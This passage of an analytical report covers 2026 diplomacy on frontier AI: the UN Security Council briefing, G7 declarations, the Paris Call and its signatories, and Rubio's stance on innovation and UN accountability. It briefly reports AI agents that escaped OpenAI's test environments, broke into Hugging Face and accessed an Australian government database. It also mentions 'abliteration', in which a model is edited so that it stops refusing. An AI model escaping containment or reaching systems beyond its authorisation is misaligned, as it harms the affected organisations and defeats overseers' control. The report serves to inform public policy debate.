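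If governments learn of accidents only when companies choose to disclose them, they can't tell whether the summer of 2026 was unusual. His claim gained some support the same day, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

### What the invited speakers proposed

Four outsiders briefed the Council: Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Altman came in person, while Amodei and Delangue spoke by video. Amodei said that poorly managed AI could be a risk to all of humanity. Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

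All four wanted better information about accidents. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio proposed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for fast, accurate reporting and secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share new vulnerabilities. Amodei suggested that states notify one another of incidents significant to global security. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, went furthest on disclosure, suggesting that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

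Altman and Amodei also wanted common international standards for testing frontier AI. Amodei said these should cover misuse and loss of control, and that states would need ways to assess models and verify each other's commitments. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman added that developers, which would include his own company, should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe.

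Bengio's demands were broader. He warned of catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power and loss of control, and called for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wanted licensing for frontier AI. The United States had come close to such licensing on its own over the summer.

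Delangue partly disagreed. He thought the greatest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He warned that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human could frighten the public into bad decisions, and he recommended open-source tools to spread capability more widely. His company hosts such tools, so he had a commercial interest in recommending them, just as Altman and Amodei, who run large laboratories, had a commercial interest in testing standards.

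### What the governments said

Barrot compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age. He said that, as with the atom, the international community must regulate AI to make the most of its potential and avoid the worst. He also brought up HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the kind of imagery Delangue had objected to. He said AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. 尚 and 谭 (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, that he urged states to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI.

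Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected this. He said worries about control were not a reason to pause AI's development "or to constrain it with new global governance structure". The United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits. He accepted that governments would talk about AI, but said such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

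Kratsios's reply answered Barrot, who had asked for a global mechanism, but the part about a pause addressed something stronger than most of the proposals before the Council. A government can report incidents or agree on how to test a model while its companies keep building. His argument about "drift" is more serious because it explains why an administration might refuse even modest steps. On that view, a common definition of an incident leads to a reporting duty, then to inspections, and finally to a body with power over American companies. But a state can agree to the early steps and decline the later ones, and the United States has more power than most to do so.

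Britain sided with France. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, said technology leaders were right to tell governments "in stark terms" that they could not be left to prevent disaster alone. He said governments had to ensure that AI was safe and companies were transparent, and that people could enjoy the full benefits only with regulation. He promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, aiming for a single set of global standards. The United States will set the G7's agenda that year.

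China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. The Center on International Cooperation described the American and Chinese responses as opposites. Russia's deputy representative thought that human control over AI was the first condition for reducing its risks, but that each state should decide its own controls. He wanted any dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. Russia was therefore closer than France to the American position on who should make the rules.

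### What came of the meeting

The meeting was a briefing, at which the Council hears from speakers and need not decide anything. News reports from that day mention no vote, resolution or new body. A binding resolution on AI would not have passed anyway, since the United States has a veto.

Barrot nevertheless called the meeting the first stage of an international effort at regulation that would take time but was "irreversible". It was fair to call it a first stage, because France had put the subject before the Council and got the heads of the companies concerned to answer questions about international security in public. But "irreversible" was a hope, since the presidency passes to another member every month and nothing that happened on 23 September obliges the next holder to return to the subject. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, judged that the UN was not leading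 on AI but had not yet been shut out.

France had a more practical option in November, when it would again be chair, this time of the G7. The United States could still block a text there, but China and Russia would not take part.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's remarks on the dangers of AI changed unevenly over these weeks. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026). Eight days later, at the UN, he mocked the same fears but also said "we have to be careful" and that every major new technology brings challenges.

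On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump saw AI at least partly as a matter of national security, as he had in his order of 2 June. It also contrasts with his use of the word "hoax", although a president can consistently dismiss the risk of human extinction and worry about cyberattacks.

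In early November, shortly before Rubio left for Paris, Trump went further, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). His officials had been applying the same condition since 2025. Rules that China also followed might meet it, but Trump had rejected the global forum where most other governments wanted to negotiate them.

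## May to 9 November 2026: France's security framing and the Paris Call

France raised AI at nearly every stage of its G7 presidency, and over six months it shifted its emphasis from spreading the technology towards the dangers of the most powerful models. In May the United States agreed to a text that favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to risk. By 9 November France was collecting signatures for the Paris Call, a document outside the G7 that names loss of control as a risk and that the United States did not sign.

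### The digital ministers' declaration of 29 May

The G7 Digital and Technology Ministers met in Paris on 29 May, two weeks before Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models and before the accidents of July. They jointly issued the *G7 Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), so the United States accepted the whole text. Its four priorities were secure AI, AI adoption by small businesses, a resilient digital sector that uses fewer resources, and the protection of minors online.

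The ministers recognised that AI systems might have design flaws or cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They called for a "pro-innovation approach to addressing these risks", governments that understand advanced AI, and technology that makes societies more resilient. They did not mention loss of control. They wanted AI to be "secure, responsible and trustworthy", whereas the Japanese government was still using the older phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in October. They may have dropped "safe" as a concession to Washington, since Vance had told the 2025 Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

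The practical commitments on security were modest and did not oblige companies to do anything. The ministers praised the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched during its 2023 G7 presidency. Under that process, developers voluntarily report how they manage risks. The ministers also promised talks on making countries' risk assessments comparable, and further exchanges among experts on detecting AI-generated content.

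The ministers offered more on adoption. They agreed on a shared vocabulary for degrees of "openness" in AI, backed a tool to help small firms judge whether they were ready to use it, and committed to "powering AI now and in the future". An American official could have defended nearly all of this at home, where the White House was also calling for open models and wider use. The ministers only "note" the French presidency's work on saving energy and resources, which in diplomatic language is weaker than welcoming it. The passage on energy also contains two stray closing brackets. Negotiators put square brackets around wording they have not settled, so energy may have been harder to agree on than the risks of AI.

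### Évian and the "trusted partners"

The G7 leaders met at Évian from 15 to 17 June and devoted the last day to AI security, according to Soumillon (2026), in *G7 : l'IA au menu avant un diner Trump-Macron a Versailles*. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still switched off after the Commerce Department's order of 12 June, so the other six governments were discussing AI security with the United States just after it had cut off their companies and researchers from both models.

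The leaders promised closer ties on AI and worked on a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, as reported in iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Trump's order of 2 June had used the same phrase for the organisations that get early access to strong models. Allied governments had an interest in similar access, because a model that can find flaws in American power grids and banks can find them in European ones too.

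Washington could accept such a scheme without giving up its innovation-first position. The scheme would not limit what American companies may build, and it would encourage allies to rely on American technology, which was the aim of the White House's 2025 strategy. Depending on its terms, it could also let the United States decide who counts as trusted. That is the weak point for the allies, because a government that gets access as a favour can lose it as quickly as Anthropic's customers did in June.

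What the United States accepted at Évian is less clear than what it accepted in May. A promise of closer ties does not commit anyone to a particular arrangement, and later documents do not specify one. The Paris Call refers only to "the G7 Evian AI meeting" and names no text from it. The secret framework that the Trump administration reportedly finalised in August did not clarify what had been accepted.

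### The chair's statement of 20 October

The digital ministers met again on 20 October, this time online, to follow up on the May meeting and Évian. The French minister for AI and digital affairs hosted the meeting, which included all the G7 members, the EU and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that does much of the G7's technical work on AI. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for the discussion of minors online. France thus kept the talks on AI security among close partners, a month after taking the subject to the UN Security Council, which includes China and Russia.

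The result on AI security was a chair's statement, which 春夏冬 describes from the Japanese government's translation. The statement covers frontier models specifically and divides their risks into two groups. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious actors, for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The warning about misuse closely matches the May declaration, but the one about loss of control is new. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July, between the two documents.

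According to the statement, the ministers discussed how developers could identify and reduce risks at every stage, including before putting a model on the market. It notes the need for G7 members to coordinate how they share information about risks and incidents. For this work, it points to existing bodies, such as national testing institutes, international standards organisations, the OECD and the Hiroshima process, and to voluntary cooperation with developers. It does not call for a pause in development, which Kratsios had argued against at the UN in September.

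The Hiroshima process suggests what voluntary cooperation can deliver. Nineteen organisations published reports in the first round in April 2025, and 31 did so under a revised format in October 2026. A common format makes the reports easier to compare. But developers still decide whether to take part, and they write their own reports, so the scheme does little to address Barrot's complaint that governments hear only of the accidents that somebody reports to them.

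The most concrete idea was a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, particularly if something serious happened quickly. The G7 already had four relevant channels:

- a working group on digital affairs and technology;
- a working group of national cybersecurity agencies;
- a group of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities;
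- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belonged to the foreign ministers' side of the G7 under the French presidency.

An accident like the one in July could concern all four channels at once, and none of them is clearly in charge. A senior group could decide who calls whom, but it could also become a fifth channel without clear authority. The statement lists the group as only one of several options, and the ministers did not set it up.

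Because this was a chair's statement, American participation in the meeting does not show what Washington accepted. One sentence, however, suggests a point on which the members did not all agree. In it, the French presidency, rather than the ministers together, recognised that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and that their risks and opportunities are therefore "inherently global". A chair usually attributes a view to itself alone when it cannot attribute it to every member. Almost the same sentence appeared in the Paris Call less than three weeks later. No source identifies who, if anyone, objected to it in October, but it is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's view that AI governance has to be local.

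### What France wanted from the foreign ministers

By then President Emmanuel Macron was treating AI as a matter of national defence. Loupia (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* that he devoted an entire defence council to it on 14 October. The defence council is a closed meeting in which the French president takes security decisions with senior ministers and military and intelligence chiefs. France was asking other governments to move faster than its own parliament had. Almost two years after the EU's deadline, Loupia noted, the National Assembly had still not debated in full session the cybersecurity law on which French companies' security duties depended.

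France scheduled a session on AI and international security for the foreign ministers' meeting in November. Barrot had already said he was worried about models that act outside their designers' limits, easier access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, and accidents that nobody reports to governments.

His aim for the G7 was mainly organisational. On 10 November he said that the ministers had discussed AI, and he called for a new form of coordination that included foreign ministers, according to Haberler's *Fransa Dışişleri Bakanı Barrot, G7'de yapay zeka için yeni koordinasyon istedi* (2026). This resembles the high-level group that the digital ministers had considered three weeks earlier, with diplomats added.

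There is a good case for including foreign ministries. If an American company's agent breaks into a system in France or Australia, the two governments have to talk, which is what foreign ministries are for. They also handle negotiations at the UN, where the G7 members had contradicted one another in September. But few diplomats can judge whether a model is dangerous, and digital ministers and cybersecurity agencies already had their own groups. Barrot's proposal makes much more sense for warning other governments and managing a crisis than for setting technical standards.

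France was asking the G7 for less than it had sought at the UN, where Barrot had urged a global mechanism for governing AI. Coordination among seven allied governments would give the UN no new powers, and China could not use it to shape the rules, which removed two of Washington's usual objections. The Americans could still object that a standing group tends to take on new tasks.

### The text of the Paris Call

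While the foreign ministers met on 9 November, Macron held a separate meeting on AI and security at the Élysée Palace, with many participants joining by video. The guests, listed in the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), included the leaders of eight other countries, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, representatives of the UN and the OECD, the heads of seven AI companies, and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. The meeting produced the Paris Call, which the Élysée published that evening as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

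The signatories committed in broad terms to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to hold everyone in the industry responsible according to their role, and to share information about incidents. The risks they named go further than those in the May declaration and include misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

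The promises vary a good deal in strength:

| Subject | Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | All signatories | To publish findings that are not sensitive, in a standard format, and to create a public repository |
| Outside testing | Developers | To support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers | To have mechanisms that can stop models within their control, including during training and internal use |
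| Incident alerts | All signatories | To share information, and to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help |
| Large-scale damage | Governments | To recognise that laws must make clear who is responsible, including across borders |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer secure and confidential channels for raising concerns |

The shutdown promise is the firmest one for companies. It is not qualified by "where appropriate", and it covers models that a company is still training or using only internally. This coverage matters because the agents in the July accident escaped from OpenAI's own test environments. But the promise is limited to what is "within their control", and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off the copies that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledged a related danger, "abliteration", in which someone edits a model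 so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They did not say how to prevent it, and they also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models.

The text is least clear on outside testing. In one passage the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A few lines later, the developers promise only to support such evaluation where it is appropriate, and then add "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test its models can fairly say that it complies, and a company that decides such testing is not appropriate in a particular case can probably say the same.

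The section on alerts has a similar weakness. The signatories called rapid alert systems "essential" and wanted governments and companies to agree on how to classify incidents, which Bengio had also requested at the Security Council. But they set no deadline for companies to report and did not define a serious incident. A warning system needs both, because otherwise each company decides during an accident whether it is serious enough to report and how long it can wait.

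### Who signed and who stayed out

Six countries and ten companies signed, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society organisations also signed, including Bengio's LawZero. The text remained open to new signatures.

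The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and leaves out Sakana AI, which makes nine countries and nine companies. Those nine countries are France and the eight whose leaders the Élysée listed as attending, so the Dutch list may just record who was at the meeting. News coverage late on 10 November still gave six countries. The published texts also differ slightly, since the French and Dutch versions call for urgent results on "verification" and the Canadian one lacks the word.

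Only two of the G7's seven members are on the Canadian list. If Britain and Japan also signed, the total is four. Germany, Italy and the United States are on neither list, although companies from all three countries signed.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that China, Google and Meta had not signed either. Google's absence is a significant gap because it is one of the few companies that build frontier models. Several of the signatories are not among those few. Synthesia, for example, makes AI video presenters, and Hugging Face mostly hosts other people's models. The ten signatures therefore cover less of the frontier than they appear to. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models had caused the accidents Barrot cited, did sign, even though their own government had declined to.

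Bessent's presence shows that the administration was willing to discuss the subject. Kratsios's objection to global governance does not fit the Paris Call well, since the Call uses the standards of "competent national authorities" and creates no international body. His warning about drift fits better, because the signatories agreed to explore a cooperation mechanism without saying what it might become. With China absent, the Call could not meet Trump's condition that guardrails should not leave the United States behind, although its loose promises would do little to slow anyone down.

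### The criticism that the Call lacks teeth

Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said the Call lacked teeth. The text supports this criticism, as it sets no deadline for any of the signatories' promises and no penalty for breaking them. It also sets no common risk limits, meaning levels of danger at which every developer would have to stop training a model or hold back its release. Two companies could therefore run the same test, find the same dangerous ability and make opposite decisions while both keeping their promises.

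Macron gave a more favourable account, writing that the meeting had obtained commitments "from everyone" on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. This was an exaggeration, because the US Treasury Secretary took part but his government did not sign. Macron also left out the qualifications on outside testing.

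A better defence is that only legislatures can impose penalties, so a declaration drafted for companies and governments to sign on the same day was never going to contain them. The Call gives national authorities an agreed list of subjects to legislate on, and it gives journalists and employees a public promise to hold companies to. The commitment to publish test results in a standard format could be useful even without sanctions, because outsiders could compare developers' results. But this defence works only if action follows, and the text sets no deadline for judging whether the signatories have failed.

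### How far "security-focused" describes France

France's choice of forums supports the label. Within two months it took AI to the Security Council, a defence council, and a foreign ministers' meeting. The risks it named were also the kind a security ministry handles, and it said less in these forums about jobs, copyright or discrimination.

But the same government was promoting AI energetically. The Paris Call opens by describing responsible AI development and reliable AI systems as "unprecedented drivers of economic, scientific, and social progress", and its stated ambition is "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption". Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, France's best-known AI company, attended the meeting. According to La Lettre's *Sommet Adopt AI* (2026), Paris was to host the Adopt AI summit later in November under Macron's patronage, and start-ups could pitch to 40 senior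 military and civilian figures at a private dinner beforehand.

On 2 December the French presidency announced a public-private initiative for European research in "sovereign" AI (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The same day it published another "Paris call", for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness.

Mistral accepted the same promises as OpenAI, and the Call contains nothing that would exempt a French model. It does protect open-weight development, in which Mistral and Hugging Face both have a stake. A sceptic in Washington could see this as some support for the suspicion that France wanted rules for frontier models because American companies build most of them. But the July accident had also given France a reason to worry that was unrelated to market share.

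The French government argued that people and businesses will adopt AI more readily if they trust it, and that credible testing creates trust. The digital ministers, including the American one, had signed a version of this argument in May, when they called secure and trustworthy AI a foundation for "accelerating innovation, trust, and adoption". Kratsios had made a similar point about public distrust. When France spoke of sovereignty, it also had a second kind of security in mind. After the June shutdown, a country without capable models of its own could reasonably count its dependence on foreign models among its risks.

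## 9 November 2026: what Rubio said on arrival and what it meant

Rubio announced his aims on AI and the United Nations in a two-sentence post on X on the morning of 9 November. He did not explain either aim or ask the allies for anything specific. He restated existing American policy on AI. His call for "real accountability" at the UN most probably meant that the organisation should answer for its money and work, not that AI companies should answer to the UN.

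### The wording of the post

RIA Novosti had published a full Russian translation of what Rubio wrote by 9:16 a.m. Paris time. According to that translation, he wrote that he had just arrived in France for the G7 foreign ministers' meeting, and that "we" would focus on ensuring real accountability at the UN and on promoting an approach that prioritizes innovation, to secure the future of superintelligence. This wording has been translated into Russian and back into English, so it is good evidence of what he meant but not of his exact words.

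About two hours later, EFE reported in Spanish that Rubio had "said" much the same on arrival, probably paraphrasing the same X post. Although "said" might suggest that he had spoken to journalists, *Marco Rubio lleva al G7 debate sobre la ONU y la IA* (Solórzano, 2026), a report in a Venezuelan newspaper, also traced the statement to his X account.

In the Russian version, Rubio promotes an approach that ranks innovation above other goals, while in EFE's Spanish version he promotes an agenda on innovation, which could be just a list of projects. The Russian version is safer to rely on because it is a direct quotation and fits the administration's record better.

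The agencies also disagreed about whom Rubio meant by "we". RIA Novosti took him to be describing his own intentions, while Solórzano reported that all seven governments would take up the two subjects. If he meant all seven governments, his description of the meeting differed from France's plan. France had scheduled AI as a question of international security, and Lee did not include the UN among the main topics.

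The verb "secure" is also ambiguous. Securing the future of a technology can mean making it safe or making sure that it arrives and prospers. A French diplomat could easily have accepted the first meaning, but the second is much more likely because the word appears next to a promise to put innovation first.

Rubio did not mention AI or the UN in his departure post the day before, which Free Press Journal printed in the original English. He did make a general request of the allies, saying the United States would "press for greater burden sharing from our partners".

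### The State Department's announcement and the remarks in Florida

The State Department had announced the trip on Friday 6 November. *Rubio to travel to Paris to meet G7 foreign ministers next week* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ammon News, quotes the brief statement as saying that Rubio would "advance American interests in engagements with his G7 counterparts". It also reports that France had moved the meeting from Marseille at a late stage because of nationwide protests. RIA Novosti's report on the announcement added little beyond the dates. Neither report mentions AI or the UN.

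The department had been more specific before the March meeting, though it did not list AI then either. The areas of focus it listed were the war in Ukraine, the Middle East and "threats across the world to peace and stability", according to the Associated Press' *Rubio plans travel to France to sell Iran war* (2026).

Rubio seems to have presented AI as an American aim for the Paris trip only after he arrived. He may not have improvised, since France had put the subject on the programme and any American minister would have needed a position on it. But governments usually prepare their allies before bringing them a new proposal, and the announcement contains no sign that one was coming.

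Rubio had spoken to reporters separately on 8 November, before his flight from Homestead Air Reserve Base in Florida. He answered questions, so the reporters partly chose the subjects. On Ukraine, he said there had been some progress on what security guarantees could look like after the war, but nothing was final, and the talks in Abu Dhabi might bring more progress. On Iran, he said the two sides were not close to a breakthrough and called the Iranian demands unacceptable, though Trump still preferred diplomacy. He also defended the American campaign against the International Criminal Court (ICC).

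Some coverage treated the two occasions as one. In *Marco Rubio Attends G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting. Here Are His Priorities*, written for the conservative American site Townhall, Curtis (2026) listed AI, Iran, Ukraine and "UN reform" as Rubio's priorities. That is a fair summary of the trip, but the reported remarks from Florida do not help explain what he wanted on AI.

In Paris, Rubio also said the Republican losses in the midterms would not affect the administration's foreign policy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump’s foreign policy ‘won’t change’ after election losses*. The allies therefore had little reason to read his post as the start of a softer line on AI or the UN.

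### What an innovation agenda could ask of allies

Neither Rubio's post nor the reported announcement of his trip contains a specific request about AI. Any list of what the United States wanted is inferred from what the administration had said and done elsewhere.

The most obvious reading is that Washington wanted lighter AI rules, since Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris in February 2025. But the ministers at the Quai d'Orsay could not have delivered them. The European Commission must propose any change to the EU's AI Act, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve it. Britain and Canada legislate through their own parliaments. Japan already had light rules, since the AI law it passed in 2025 aims to promote the technology and contains no penalties for companies.

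A second possibility, that allies should buy American, has stronger support in the administration's documents. Exports to allies were central to the White House strategy of July 2025. Foreign ministers do not buy data centres, but they can discourage rules that favour domestic suppliers. However, that request would have been awkward after the June shutdown of Anthropic's models.

Shared research would have been easier for the allies to accept. In the autumn of 2025 the United States signed bilateral technology agreements with Britain and Japan that covered joint work on AI, but that December it suspended work on the British one over unrelated trade disputes. The administration evidently saw research cooperation as something to exchange for concessions, which makes a common G7 programme less likely.

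Energy is the weakest candidate. AI data centres need a lot of electricity, but the energy talks in Paris were mostly about Iran. Rubio could have linked energy to AI, for example by offering American gas for European power stations, but nothing in his post suggests that he planned to.

Foreign ministers could most easily have given Rubio diplomatic support at the UN. They instruct their countries' ambassadors in New York, so he could have asked them to oppose new UN bodies or programmes on AI. Such a request would connect the two halves of his post, because a smaller UN with fewer tasks would have less room to govern AI. No report shows that he made it, and it would have been difficult, since Britain and France had argued in the Security Council for global rules less than seven weeks earlier.

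Rubio may also have been looking ahead to the American presidency of the G7 in 2027. A government that will soon set the agenda gains little by pressing for detailed commitments in the final weeks of another country's presidency. It may prefer to announce a theme and work out the details later.

### Two readings of "real accountability"

The second half of Rubio's post can be misunderstood because he put "accountability" and "superintelligence" in the same sentence. It could mean that the UN should answer to its members for its spending and its mandates (the tasks members give it through resolutions), or that AI developers should answer to the UN. The second reading has some basis, since some of those developers had appeared before the Security Council in September and many governments wanted international oversight of their work.

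The grammar supports the first reading. RIA Novosti's Russian and EFE's Spanish both refer to accountability "at" or "in" the UN. A translator who understood Rubio to mean companies answering to the UN would have used a different preposition, which both languages have. Solórzano rendered the phrase once as the accountability "of" the United Nations and once as greater transparency there. Curtis's "UN reform" is a looser version of the same idea.

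American policy is stronger evidence that Rubio did not want AI companies to answer to the UN. Such a demand would have contradicted Trump's speech to the General Assembly and Kratsios's statement to the Security Council, both less than two months old. That reversal would have been the main news of the Paris meeting, but reporters covered his remark as one more item in the administration's long quarrel with the UN. Solórzano explained the phrase by recalling that the administration had criticised the UN's management, demanded more transparency and called for an end to bodies and programmes it considered unnecessary.

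Rubio's two posts in November 2026 were about burden sharing and accountability, and he had used similar language before, in the same order. In December 2025, when the United States pledged $2 billion for UN humanitarian work on condition that the agencies reform, he said the new arrangement would share the burden better with other developed countries and make the UN cut duplication and accept stronger accountability and oversight.

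Rubio may also have wanted to use the UN to hold other states, such as Iran, to account. Diplomats do use the word that way, and he was thinking about Iran. But this interpretation does not appear in the reports, and the administration had put more effort into leaving UN bodies than into working through them. It is unclear whether he meant the word to cover only budgets, or also misconduct by UN staff and the political positions that UN bodies take.

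### The dispute over money

The United States is the largest contributor to the UN. The General Assembly sets each member's share of the regular budget mainly according to national income, and the American share is 22 per cent, the maximum that any country pays. The United States also pays about 26 per cent of the separate peacekeeping budget. Yet it has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, which approves both budgets. This disparity is the core of the American complaint, which is much older than the Trump administration.

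The other G7 members have a similar interest in how the UN spends its money. Their shares of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027 are:

| Country | Share of the UN regular budget |
|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% |
| Japan | 6.9% |
| Germany | 5.7% |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% |
| France | 3.9% |
| Italy | 2.8% |
| Canada | 2.5% |

The G7 countries together pay almost half of the organisation's budget, and the six allies together pay more than the United States, so the G7 was a sensible place to raise the subject. China pays 20 per cent, though its share was much smaller two decades ago, so Washington cannot complain that it carries the cost alone.

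Members owe these sums, and the United States had stopped paying much of its share. In early February 2026 UN officials said the United States owed $2.19 billion to the regular budget, more than 95 per cent of the total owed by all members. That debt equalled almost three years of American dues. The United States owed another $2.4 billion for current and past peacekeeping. Later that month it paid about $160 million. The amounts will have changed by November.

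Part of the peacekeeping debt arises because a 1994 US law caps American payments at 25 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, while the UN charges slightly more. The difference accumulates unless Congress lifts the cap. Most of the regular-budget debt results from political choices. In August 2025, for example, the administration cancelled money for international organisations that Congress had already approved.

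The UN replies that the Charter legally obliges every member, including the United States, to pay its assessed share. Guterres's spokesman said this after the United States announced a large round of withdrawals in January 2026. Guterres warned the same month that the organisation was close to financial collapse. He also complained about a rule that requires the UN to credit unspent money back to its members, even when the money went unspent because they had never paid it. The EU regularly urges all members to pay in full, on time and without conditions.

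A debtor that demands accountability can be accused of helping to cause the disorder it complains about. An agency that does not know whether a fifth of its budget will arrive cannot plan well, and sudden cuts tend to fall on whatever is easiest to stop rather than what is least useful. The Americans answer that withholding money works, and there is a precedent. Under a 1999 law, Congress released $926 million in old debts in stages, in return for reforms. The General Assembly then lowered the maximum share from 25 to 22 per cent.

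That episode is better evidence for bargaining than for simply not paying, because Congress had written down its conditions and the UN knew what it would receive for meeting them. In November 2026 Rubio didn't name any conditions or a sum.

### Withdrawals and the UN's own reforms

The administration had also been leaving parts of the UN system. Trump ended American participation in the Human Rights Council in February 2025, and the withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect in January 2026. The withdrawal from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, was due to take effect at the end of December 2026, seven weeks after the Paris meeting.

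Trump took the largest single step on 7 January 2026, when he ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations. Of these, 31 were UN entities, including the UN's climate convention, its population fund and UN Women. Rubio defended the decision by calling such institutions redundant, mismanaged, wasteful or opposed to American interests. Only some of these are complaints about accountability in the ordinary sense, because a well-run agency with clean accounts could still promote a policy that the White House dislikes.

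Germany or Japan could readily support better audits and fewer overlapping programmes, since they also pay for those programmes, but they had no comparable reason to help close a climate body whose work they wanted. The Associated Press's *G7 talks in Paris try to tackle unresolved global crises* (2026) listed international organisations, along with Ukraine and Iran, among the subjects on which the ministers in Paris clearly differed.

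The UN had its own reform programme, UN80, which Guterres launched in March 2025 and named after the organisation's eightieth anniversary. Its three parts were finding savings in administration, reviewing mandates, and considering structural changes such as merging agencies.

The review of mandates gave the American critics some useful evidence. In 2024 the UN system supported 27,000 meetings and its Secretariat produced 1,100 reports, many of which few people read. But the Secretariat cannot stop writing reports that member states have requested. Governments, including those of the G7, are therefore largely accountable for the mandates, because they vote for them and rarely vote to end them.

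Guterres proposed a regular budget for 2026 about 15 per cent smaller than the 2025 budget, with almost 19 per cent fewer posts. The General Assembly approved $3.45 billion, a cut of about 7 per cent. Washington could say that its pressure had produced the savings and that they were too small, and Guterres could reply that he had offered to cut more than the members accepted. Both claims fit the figures, but his reply suggests that a minister who wanted deeper cuts should have directed some of his demands at other governments.

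Rubio's assurance that the elections had changed nothing is least convincing on UN funding. Congress appropriates the money for UN dues, and its new Democratic majority could vote for larger payments. But it could not easily make the administration rejoin an agency or, as the funding cancellations of 2025 had shown, pay the full amount.

### The International Criminal Court

The ICC is separate from the UN, though Rubio's comments about it in Florida might suggest that it was part of what he meant by accountability at the UN. A 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute, created the court to try individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Its own member states elect the judges and provide most of its money, though the UN Security Council can refer situations to it and ask it to suspend a case for a year. The UN's own court in The Hague, the International Court of Justice,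 deals with disputes between states.

The United States never joined the ICC, while the other six G7 members belong to it. According to Lee, the administration was pushing to dismantle the court and had imposed severe sanctions on it and some of its employees, on the grounds that it was trying to investigate Americans. Another major grievance was the court's November 2024 arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

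Rubio said that allies who disliked the American measures should persuade the ICC to "wake up" and realise that it has no jurisdiction over citizens of countries outside it. Under the Rome Statute, however, the court can try a national of any country for a crime committed on a member's territory. Supporters argue that this is unremarkable, because a state may prosecute foreigners for crimes they commit within its borders and may delegate that power to a court it has joined. American governments have long replied that delegating it to an international court is different, because the accused's country has not consented and has no say in how the court works.

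The American objection has some political force, but Washington has not applied it consistently. President Biden called the court's 2023 warrant for Vladimir Putin justified, even though Russia is not a member either. That case also rested on crimes committed in Ukraine, which had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

The allies could not have given Rubio what he asked for even if they had agreed with him. Member states may not instruct the International Criminal Court's judges. They could amend its rule on jurisdiction, but seven-eighths of them would have to ratify the change. Britain, Canada, France and Germany, but not Italy, had joined a statement by 79 countries in February 2025 that supported the court's independence and warned that sanctions would harm its work.

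The dispute was more personal for the French and Canadian ministers. In August 2025 Rubio had announced sanctions on four more ICC officials, including the French judge Nicolas Guillou and the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost. Such sanctions freeze any assets the person has in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them, so they can also cut a judge off from credit cards and online services that American companies provide.

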